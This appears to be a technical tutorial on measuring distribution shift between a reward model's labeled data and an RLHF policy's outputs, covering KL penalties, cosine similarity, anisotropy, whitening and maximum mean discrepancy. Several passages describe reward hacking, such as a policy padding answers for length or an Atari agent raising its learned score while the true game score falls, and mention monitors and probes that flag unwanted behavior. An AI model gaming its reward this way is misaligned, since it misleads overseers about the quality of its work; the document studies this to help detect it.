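# Measuring distribution shift between training data and model outputs in representation space

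## Training data, model outputs and the models that judge them

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to handle. In language model training, this mismatch arises when a judge model, trained on a fixed collection of human-labeled texts, scores new text written by a language model. The new text drifts away from the labeled collection, partly because the language model is trained on the judge's scores. To measure the drift, researchers convert both sets of texts into vectors (lists of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand long) and compare them using cosine similarity, a statistical distance, a density estimate, or visual inspection of a two-dimensional plot.

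Computing vectors costs much less than collecting human labels, so a distance that rose whenever the judge began to fail would save a lot of labeling. Whether a given distance does this depends heavily on the choice of prompts, the network layer and the length of the responses, which can seem like minor details.

### A lab and its reward model

Suppose a lab has a language model that summarizes forum posts. The lab samples two summaries of each post from this model, and a person marks the better one. These pairs form the labeled set. The lab uses them to train a reward model that can score any summary, then uses the scores to train a new language model, which starts as a copy of the original. The summaries the new model writes during training are its on-policy generations, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The full procedure is called reinforcement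 learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the summarizing of Reddit posts as one of its main tests.

Inside, a reward model is typically a language model with one linear layer on top, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, describe it. If $h$ is the vector that the network computes for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ together, the layer returns a single number, $r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b$. Training fits this number to the human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ at

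$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward model's predicted preference between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. So a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and a lab cannot judge the reward model's reliability by how high its scores are.

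A monitor is built much like a reward model, but it flags unwanted behavior, such as a summary that invents a fact. Some monitors are whole language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that Baker and colleagues used to look for flaws in another model's written reasoning. A probe is the smallest kind of monitor, usually a linear classifier $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ fitted to a network's internal activations without changing the network. The top layer of a reward model and a linear probe are thus both a single direction in a space of vectors, learned from labeled texts. RLHF pushes the new model's text directly toward whatever the reward model scores highly, but if a monitor plays no part in training, any drift in the text it reads is only a by-product of that training.

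### From text to vector

A network breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for each token. A 32-layer network therefore computes 1,920 vectors for a 60-token summary. Comparing texts requires one vector per text, so researchers have to choose how to get a single vector from these.

The lab first chooses an encoder, which can be the new model, the reward model or an outside embedding model, and then a layer. The choice of encoder matters because the same two collections can look close in one space and far apart in another. Early layers stay close to the words themselves, while later layers are closer to what the network is about to output. The reward model's final layer is particularly appealing because the score is a linear function of that layer's vector, so the score can't change unless the vector does.

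The last choice is how to combine the token vectors into one. In most current language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. Last-token pooling uses that vector alone. Reward models usually compute their scores from it too, but it is sensitive to endings, and a summary that ends with a full stop may land far from one cut off by a length limit. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. This is steadier, but averages over more tokens vary less, so long responses tend to cluster more tightly than short ones simply because of their length. If the average includes the prompt, the prompt can dominate it. With a 400-token post and a 40-token summary, ten elevenths of the average would come from the post.

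### Why the new model drifts

The lab trains the new model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for straying from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new model and averages the log ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

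The KL divergence between the new model and the starting model is zero when the two agree. A value of 3 means that the new model's responses are, in the geometric average, about 20 times more likely under the new model than under the old one. KL divergence needs only probabilities, not vectors. Because it compares the two models prompt by prompt, it does not detect a change in the prompts themselves. It also does not measure distance from the labeled set if the labeled responses came from a mixture of older models.

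Zhao derives the policy that maximizes the penalized score, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the default in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against another response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the drift is deliberate, since the lab trains the model to move probability toward high-scoring responses.

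If the reward model's score is true quality plus an error, $r = r^* + e$, the exponential splits into $\exp(r^*/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$. Training therefore favors an overrated response as strongly as one that is better by the same amount. Zhao gives a common example, in which people often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out something important, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the new model pads its answers. Getting a high score without the quality it should reflect is called reward hacking.

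In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted reward models to be accurate on states the agent had never visited, but saw no principled way to achieve this. They reproduced an Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score plummeted. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote that the reward model is "inaccurate off-distribution, which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". By then, Gao and colleagues had fitted scaling laws to this overoptimization. Casper and colleagues also noted that overoptimization is hard to detect without fresh labels from the region the policy is exploring. They suggested tracking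 KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models, neither of which requires new labels.

Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a two-dimensional example. Points in a square stand in for responses, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a tiny network that learns from points near the center, where it ranks pairs well. As the policy moves away from the center, the reward model becomes less accurate, and the true reward rises for a while and then declines. Retraining the reward model on the same labels, weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce each point, corrects the ranking and lets the policy approach the optimum in three rounds. Extra labels from the old distribution would not do this, because when a model is too simple to represent human preferences everywhere, its best fit depends on where the training data lie.

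Their evidence for this account is weaker on real summaries. In one set of runs, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose from 59.6% to 71.7%, but restarting the KL penalty from a more recent policy while keeping the old reward model was enough to reach 67.5%. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which makes them nearly uniform.

Drift does not always do damage. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with an answer key for all 25,600 sampled answers. The answers changed during training, but the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. The reward separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The run is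 a clear example of a judge staying steady while the policy changes, but it is a mild test because it lasted only 100 steps and used questions with checkable answers.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, restate the old worry as a bound. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\text{average score} - \text{average true quality}\big| \;\le\; C \cdot \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_{\text{new}} \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}.$$

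The averages on the left are taken over the new model's responses. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution the labeled set was drawn from, and $\chi^2$ is a divergence related to KL but based on squared probability ratios. With no drift, $C$ equals 1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and $C = 5$, the scores are off by at most 0.5 on average, though the actual error may be smaller.

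### Three kinds of change

Tang and colleagues then bound $C$ by a product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the responses. Prompt shift occurs if, for example, the lab starts summarizing news articles instead of forum posts. RLHF itself produces response shift, in which the posts stay the same but the new model writes about them differently.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of shifts in prompts and in responses by translating English text from a summarization data set into French, Spanish and German. The reward model picked the human-preferred summary 72.3% of the time with everything in English, 70.29% with translated prompts and 65.69% with translated responses. Translating the responses therefore lowered accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts.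 Translation only crudely approximates how training changes a policy, so this ratio shouldn't be assumed to hold for shifts caused by training.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between a text and its correct label. Suppose the lab decides that summaries must no longer name private individuals. A summary that names one may have been labeled the winner last year, but the same text should now be labeled the loser. Comparing vectors cannot detect this change because the vectors depend only on the text, so every distance, density and plot would be the same even if all the labels were reversed. Detecting concept shift therefore requires new labels, unlike prompt shift and response shift, which leave traces in unlabeled text.

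A pure response shift in text can change which label goes with a given point in vector space. For example, an encoder might capture that a summary is long but not whether the length comes from detail or padding. Long summaries from the older model were mostly better, while those from the new model are mostly padded. The same vector now has a different label, even though human judgment of any given text hasn't changed.

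### Whole samples and single responses

A new model's summaries can differ from the older model's as a group even when no single summary is unlike anything in the labeled set. Suppose a tenth of the older model's summaries opened with "The author" and nine tenths of the new model's do. The two samples clearly differ, but no individual summary is odd. Conversely, one page of gibberish among ten thousand ordinary summaries is odd but hardly changes any sample-level statistic. A lab deciding whether to pay for new labels therefore needs to compare samples, while a lab deciding whether to trust the score of a particular response needs to check whether that response is unusual.

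Most measures for samples start from the mean and the covariance. The mean is the average of the vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and gives the center of the cloud of points. The covariance is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together, which gives the cloud's spread and tilt. Comparing only the means can miss a lot, because a cloud can shrink while its center stays in place. This matters for models trained with reinforcement learning, since Casper and colleagues collect evidence that such training makes a model's outputs less diverse.

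To measure how well a method detects single responses from a new source, papers again usually use AUROC, now with "from the new source" as the positive class. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect translated examples from the reward model's two output scores for each pair, and reached an AUROC of 0.73 for translated responses and 0.63 for translated prompts. The detector made many mistakes on individual examples, even though a set of French summaries differs very clearly from a set of English ones. Papers also use AUROC to measure how well a method tells good responses from bad, and a high value on one task does not imply a high value on the other.

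### A fair comparison

To measure how far the new model's writing has moved, the lab should have both models answer the same prompts. Lin and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. They kept the validation prompts, had two versions of LLaMA-3-8B write new responses, and had GPT-4 label them. Because the prompts are the same, any difference from the original responses comes from the writing. A comparison of the labeled set with live user traffic would also reflect differences in what users ask.

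Length alone can move a pooled vector. Liu and colleagues observe that Qwen models write longer answers than Llama models, and they cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which RLHF models wrote longer answers to get more reward. Pairing each new response with an older one of about the same number of tokens, or comparing responses within bands of length, controls for this effect. But the new model may be gaming the score by writing longer answers, and matching would hide that, so it is better to compute the distance both with and without matching.

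Two samples from the same source never have identical statistics, and in many dimensions the gap is large. Suppose the lab splits the labeled set at random into halves of 1,000 texts, with vectors of 4,096 coordinates that each have variance one. The distance between the two means will typically be around $\sqrt{2 \cdot 4096 / 1000} \approx 2.9$, even though there is no shift. A distance of 3 between the labeled set and the new model's responses, at the same sample size, would therefore be unremarkable. To get a baseline for no shift, the lab should repeat the random split many times, at the sample size of the real comparison, and record the spread of the distances.

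If the real comparison uses the same prompts on both sides, the split should too. This is easy with preference data because every post already has two summaries from the older model, so the lab can randomly assign one to each half. If the lab instead put the preferred summaries in one half and the rejected ones in the other, it would be measuring the distance between good and bad writing.

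## Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_d v_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2},$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus this number. Because the formula divides by both lengths, doubling a vector changes nothing. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, as Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, shows, so both distances pick the same nearest neighbors.

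### Three ways to use it for drift

The lab has one vector for each labeled summary and one for each summary by the new model. It can average each set and take the cosine between the two means. It can also take the cosine between each new summary's vector and the mean of the labeled vectors, which gives each new summary its own score. Or it can take the cosine between every new vector and every labeled one and average over all the pairs.

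These are more alike than they look. Suppose the lab first scales every vector to length one, and let $m_L$ and $m_N$ be the means of the labeled and the new vectors. Then

$$\text{between means: } \frac{m_N \cdot m_L}{\|m_N\|\,\|m_L\|}, \qquad \text{average to the labeled mean: } \frac{m_N \cdot m_L}{\|m_L\|}, \qquad \text{average over pairs: } m_N \cdot m_L.$$

All three depend only on the two means. The length of a mean of unit vectors reflects their spread. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they are spread evenly over all directions. The cosine between means cancels both lengths and so discards spread, while the average over pairs keeps them. If the new model's summaries become less diverse around the same central direction, $m_N$ gets longer and the average over pairs goes up, as if the new model had moved closer to the labeled set.

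Cosine similarity is less reliable when the data form clusters. Suppose half the labeled summaries are single sentences with the vector (1, 0), and half are bulleted lists with the vector (0, 1). If the new model writes only single sentences, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the labeled mean, as each labeled summary does. The average cosine over pairs of new and labeled summaries is 0.5, the same as over pairs of labeled summaries. Only the cosine between means changes, from 1 to 0.71. If the new model instead writes hybrids halfway between the two formats, the cosine between means is 1, although no labeled summary resembles a hybrid.

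*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) embedded about 10,000 comments by people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, and sorted the comments into stages by how experienced each reviewer was at the time. The average cosine distance to the mean of the earliest comments barely changed, from 0.677 to 0.686, and the average distance between pairs within each stage was also flat. But the shares of comments in each of eight clusters changed significantly ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$). Comments by the same reviewer aren't independent, so this p-value probably overstates the certainty.

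Individual reviewers had also changed. The means of a reviewer's early and late comments lay 0.444 apart on average, against 0.330 when Yu and colleagues shuffled each reviewer's comments. About three quarters of the 0.444 would therefore have appeared with no shift, which is why the random-split baseline matters. The reviewers drifted in different directions, so their changes canceled in the pooled average. A lab that pools many kinds of prompt could miss a shift for the same reason.

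A small cosine distance can also accompany a drastic change in the text. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly retrained eight small open models on a shared pool of the models' own writing. After five generations, with each model writing an equal share of the pool, the mean vectors were at a cosine distance of only 0.083 from where they started (a cosine similarity of about 0.92). But common function words such as "the" and "of" had fallen from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Two runs that differed only in their random seeds ended about 0.0008 apart, so the drift was roughly a hundred times the variation between seeds. Drift can also be judged against the distances between known corpora. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) makes this comparison for web corpora and finds that one corpus can move about as far over the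 years as different corpora are from each other.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of encoder. Liu and Han also measured how far apart the eight models' means were. With the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, this distance fell from 0.101 to 0.021, so the models seemed to converge, but with DeBERTa-v3 it stayed flat.

### Why unrelated texts can have a cosine of 0.99

*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving models aligned, scores drift as half the cosine distance between an early response and a later one. It notes that random vectors in high dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so unrelated responses should score about 0.5. But the cosine between vectors inside language models is often far from zero. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of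 0.99 between random pairs of hidden states in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. At that cosine, two unrelated responses would score about 0.005.

This tendency of vectors to crowd around a few shared directions is called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of $9999/10001 \approx 0.9998$. If the first coordinate is 100 for every text, it contains no information about any of them, and removing it leaves the vectors 1 and −1, whose cosine is −1.

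In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) looked for such coordinates in four language models. Cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could compute how much each term $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ contributed to the average cosine of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 99.6% of the average. One coordinate supplied 88% in the same layer of BERT, and 76% in the last layer of GPT-2. In the last layer of RoBERTa, two coordinates together supplied over 92%. In the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth.

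A large but constant coordinate would raise all cosines together, and the rest of the vector would determine which pairs are more similar. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the dominant coordinates and measured how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. With one coordinate removed from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained 3% of the variance in the originals. With three removed from GPT-2's last layer, they explained 23%. The few dominant coordinates therefore determined which pairs looked similar, as well as affecting the overall level of similarity.

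These coordinates affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Many of them responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. If a lab uses last-token pooling, a change in how often summaries end in a full stop could therefore move the cosine more than a change in their content.

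Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, fixed much of this. Cosines between words agreed better with human similarity ratings in nearly every layer, though not in the early layers of BERT. Late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, now did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied greatly from token to token.

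### Anisotropy in newer models

The four models in that study date from 2018 and 2019, but newer models have the same problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes activations in Llama and Qwen models that exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude, in a few coordinates of the intermediate layers. Their size varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Average cosines between different prompts vary too, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) finds about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in Pythia. The pooling method can change the average cosine by a similar amount. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999 when the vectors came from the final internal state of a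 Mamba model, and 0.453 when they came from averaging the same model's token outputs.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity formulas on seven sets of labeled sentence pairs, using 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Parupudi scored each formula by the rank correlation between its similarities and the human labels, and called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and well spread otherwise.

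| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | crowded |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | crowded |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | crowded |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | crowded |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | well spread |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | well spread |

On the ten well-spread encoders, cosine similarity reached an average correlation of 0.602, and the best alternative added about 0.001. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine reached only 0.324, and a rank-based similarity added 0.053. This measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, then correlates the two vectors. The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the best alternative's advantage with a rank correlation of 0.86. The average cosine of random pairs predicted it less well. In E5-large, for example,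 unrelated sentences have quite high cosine similarity, but cosine still orders pairs well.

To test whether the crowded directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. Cosine's average on the crowded encoders rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the crowded directions were the cause, although the removed directions may have contained other things too. In practice, changing the formula recovers a modest part of the loss, and a well-spread encoder usually does better than a crowded one with any formula.

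*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports more encouraging results for an alternative to cosine. Its formula gives a perfect score whenever two vectors order their coordinates in the same way. In a test of 11 models, the formula beat cosine on all three types of encoder, including general-purpose embedding models. Parupudi did not test this formula, so the results don't strictly conflict. But both studies measured agreement with human judgments about pairs of sentences, and a formula that improves this agreement won't necessarily be better at detecting drift between two collections.

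### When training does not fix the angle

Another objection is that a trained model's cosines may be arbitrary even when its vectors look well spread. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, a simple linear method for recommending items to users. The method learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

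Take two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10, and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10. Every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, so every prediction does too. But the item vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. In general, for item vectors in a matrix $B$, user vectors in $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $D$,

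$$P B^\top = (P D)(B D^{-1})^\top.$$

Whether the training objective determines a unique $D$ depends on its penalty term. If the penalty applies to the product of the learned matrices, rescaling by $D$ does not change the penalty, so the cosines are not unique. Steck and colleagues show that one valid choice of $D$ in a full-rank model makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as in standard matrix factorization, the solution is unique up to rotation. Rotation does not change cosines, so they are unique too, but they may still not reflect similarity of meaning.

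The proof covers only these linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but do not demonstrate it. Bouhsine replies that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps the vectors at length one, as contrastive training of sentence embedding models does. Contrastive training pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Scaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine concedes that the warning still applies to vectors from models trained without this constraint.

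Training a reward model fixes the score $w \cdot h$, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for the angle between two vectors $h$. Many language models multiply each coordinate by a learned constant just before the last linear layer. Moving those constants into $w$ would change the cosines between the vectors without changing any score. More generally, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that any invertible linear map keeps the information in a set of vectors but can alter their cosines. A lab that uses one frozen network for both samples will still get a repeatable cosine similarity, but its size is hard to interpret as an amount of drift.

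### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest correction is to subtract the average cosine similarity of unrelated texts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures similarity relative to the average cosine $\mu$ of unrelated questions, estimated for each model and layer. This average exceeded 0.90 for several Qwen models. With the rescaling $(\cos - \mu)/(1 - \mu)$, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. This makes scores from different models easier to compare, but it doesn't change how pairs rank within a layer, so a dominant coordinate keeps its influence.

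Centering subtracts a mean vector from every text before taking cosines. It takes almost no compute, but some choices of mean make the result useless for measuring drift. If the lab centers each sample on its own mean, it erases the shift between them. If it centers both on the labeled mean, the labeled mean becomes the zero vector, which has no defined cosine with anything. If it centers two samples of equal size on their joint mean, the two sample means become exact opposites, and their cosine is −1 however small the shift. The mean has to come from a third collection of texts, such as a large general corpus, and the result still depends on which corpus the lab picks.

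Removing a mean estimated from outside data has real but small benefits. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) estimated the mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and removed each embedding's component along it. Classification clearly improved for 29 of 38 embedding models and clearly worsened for none, but they deliberately favored models with a long mean vector, which benefit most. In a closer comparison of five models, the average change over all tasks ranged from −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points.

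Standardizing also shrinks coordinates with a large variance. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate, so a moderate sample is enough. But Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, note that the result depends on the choice of coordinates and that correlations between them remain. A direction spread over many coordinates can therefore remain dominant.

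Removing the directions of greatest variance deals with that case, and this removal raised cosine's score so much on the crowded encoders. On the well-spread ones, Parupudi found that removing ten directions lowered the score by 0.014, because those directions held useful information. The risk of losing useful information is greater when measuring drift. If the new model differs mainly in its stiffer style, and the lab computes the top directions from both samples together, one of those directions may well be the drift itself. Computing them from reference texts makes this less likely.

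Whitening is the most drastic repair. It subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors onto the directions of variance and divides by the standard deviation along each one:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu),$$

where the columns of $U$ are those directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains their variances. Afterwards every direction has variance one and no two are correlated. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021) this raised the average score on sentence-similarity tests from 62.97 to 67.77 for BERT and from 59.53 to 67.17 for RoBERTa.

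Later results were much less favorable. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) reports that whitening lowered average classification accuracy for all eight models tested, from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. On sentence similarity, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but hurt OpenAI's embeddings. Ren and colleagues found losses of 0.64 to 5.18 points on all five embedding models they whitened.

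This happens partly because whitening stretches directions with hardly any variance until they count as much as the rest, and many of these may be noise. The problem gets severe when the sample has about as many texts as the vectors have coordinates, because some estimated variances are then close to zero. Some of the LLaMA tests had fewer texts than the 4,096 coordinates. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, since Ren and colleagues used 100,000 sentences and still saw losses. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) limits the stretching by adding a small constant to each variance. Holstege and colleagues instead use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each estimated variance to allow for sampling error. Whitening with this estimator made linear probes less reliant on misleading cues, but a lab shouldn't whiten by default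 before taking cosines.

### When plain cosine is adequate

Plain cosine is a reasonable choice when the vectors come from an embedding model trained for cosine similarity and the lab wants to know whether the average content or style has moved. The lab should still check the geometry, because E5-Mistral-7B was trained this way and its vectors were crowded together anyway. It is a good sign if the largest coordinate accounts for under 1% of the variance, though this cutoff comes from short, mostly English texts. The lab should also control for length. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), pairs of programming languages whose code differed more in length tended to have lower cosines between their means, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value.

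Cosine similarity is unsuitable for measuring diversity or the mix of response types, even with an ideal encoder. If the vectors are hidden states of the reward model or the new model, a cosine of 0.99 between the two mean vectors is nearly meaningless until the lab has computed the same number for unrelated texts and for random halves of the labeled set.

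## Maximum mean discrepancy and other distances between two samples

All three ways of using cosine similarity depend only on the means of the two sets of vectors, so a set of summaries that are each halfway between two formats can look the same as a mixture of summaries in both formats. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses more of the data by comparing the similarity between the new and labeled summaries with the similarity among summaries within each set.

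### Three averages

MMD starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 for vectors a distance $\sigma$ apart and 0.01 for vectors $3\sigma$ apart. The width $\sigma$ therefore determines which vectors count as close.

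Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from one distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ independent draws from another, $Q$. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

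Suppose $P$ puts half its mass at −1 and half at +1, while $Q$ puts all its mass at 0. This is a one-dimensional version of the hybrids, since $Q$ is midway between the two clusters of $P$.

| Kernel | Within $P$ | Within $Q$ | Between | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $k(x,y) = xy$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.568 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.355 |
| Gaussian, width 10 | 0.9900993 | 1 | 0.9950125 | 0.00007 |

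With the linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means, which is zero here. For unit vectors, the linear kernel is the cosine, so the previous section's average cosine over pairs is only the third average. Adding the other two fixes one fault of the average cosine. A new model that becomes less diverse raises both the average between the sets and the average within its own set, so it no longer appears to move closer.

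The Gaussian kernel of width 1 clearly separates $P$ from $Q$. At width 10, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of the three points, so the difference almost disappears. For large widths, the squared MMD in this example is about $3/(4\sigma^4)$, so doubling the width divides it by 16.

### The largest difference in means

Gretton and colleagues define MMD in another way, which explains its name:

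$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f(y)]\big).$$

Each function $f$ assigns a number to every vector, and the MMD is the largest gap that any function in the class can produce between its averages over the two samples. The kernel determines the class. With a Gaussian kernel, the functions are weighted sums of bumps of width $\sigma$, and the norm $\|f\|$ grows as a function gets steeper or more jagged. Without a limit on the norm, a jagged enough function could separate any two finite samples, even two from the same source. If the class contained only straight lines, the gap in the example would be zero.

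The best function has a simple form. Up to scale, it is the average similarity of a point $t$ to $P$ minus its average similarity to $Q$:

$$f^*(t) \propto \mathbb{E}[k(x,t)] - \mathbb{E}[k(y,t)].$$

In the example with width 1, this difference is −0.0389 at both points of $P$ and −0.3935 at 0. The function's averages over the two samples differ by 0.3546, which is again the squared MMD. The function has norm 0.595, and rescaling it to norm one gives a gap of 0.595, the MMD itself. Gretton and colleagues call $f^*$ the witness function. A lab can compute it for every summary and read the summaries with the most extreme values, which is often a quicker way to see what has changed than looking at the distance. If a judge's error were a smooth function of this kind, the MMD would limit how much the average error could change between the samples.

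Some kernels cannot detect every difference between two distributions, however much data there is. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee covers only the vectors, so if the encoder discards the difference between detail and padding in the texts, no kernel can recover it.

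### From samples to a p-value

In practice the lab replaces the three expectations with averages over its samples. If it includes the similarity of each text to itself, which is always 1, the result is never negative but has an upward bias. For two samples of $n$ texts from the same source, the expected value is $2(1-\bar{k})/n$, where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity of two different texts. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias:

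$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimate can be slightly negative when the two sources are close. The lab should keep negative values, since rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back. The number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the number of texts, and 5,000 texts on each side require about 50 million. This takes little computation compared with computing the vectors, and Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computation grows only linearly.

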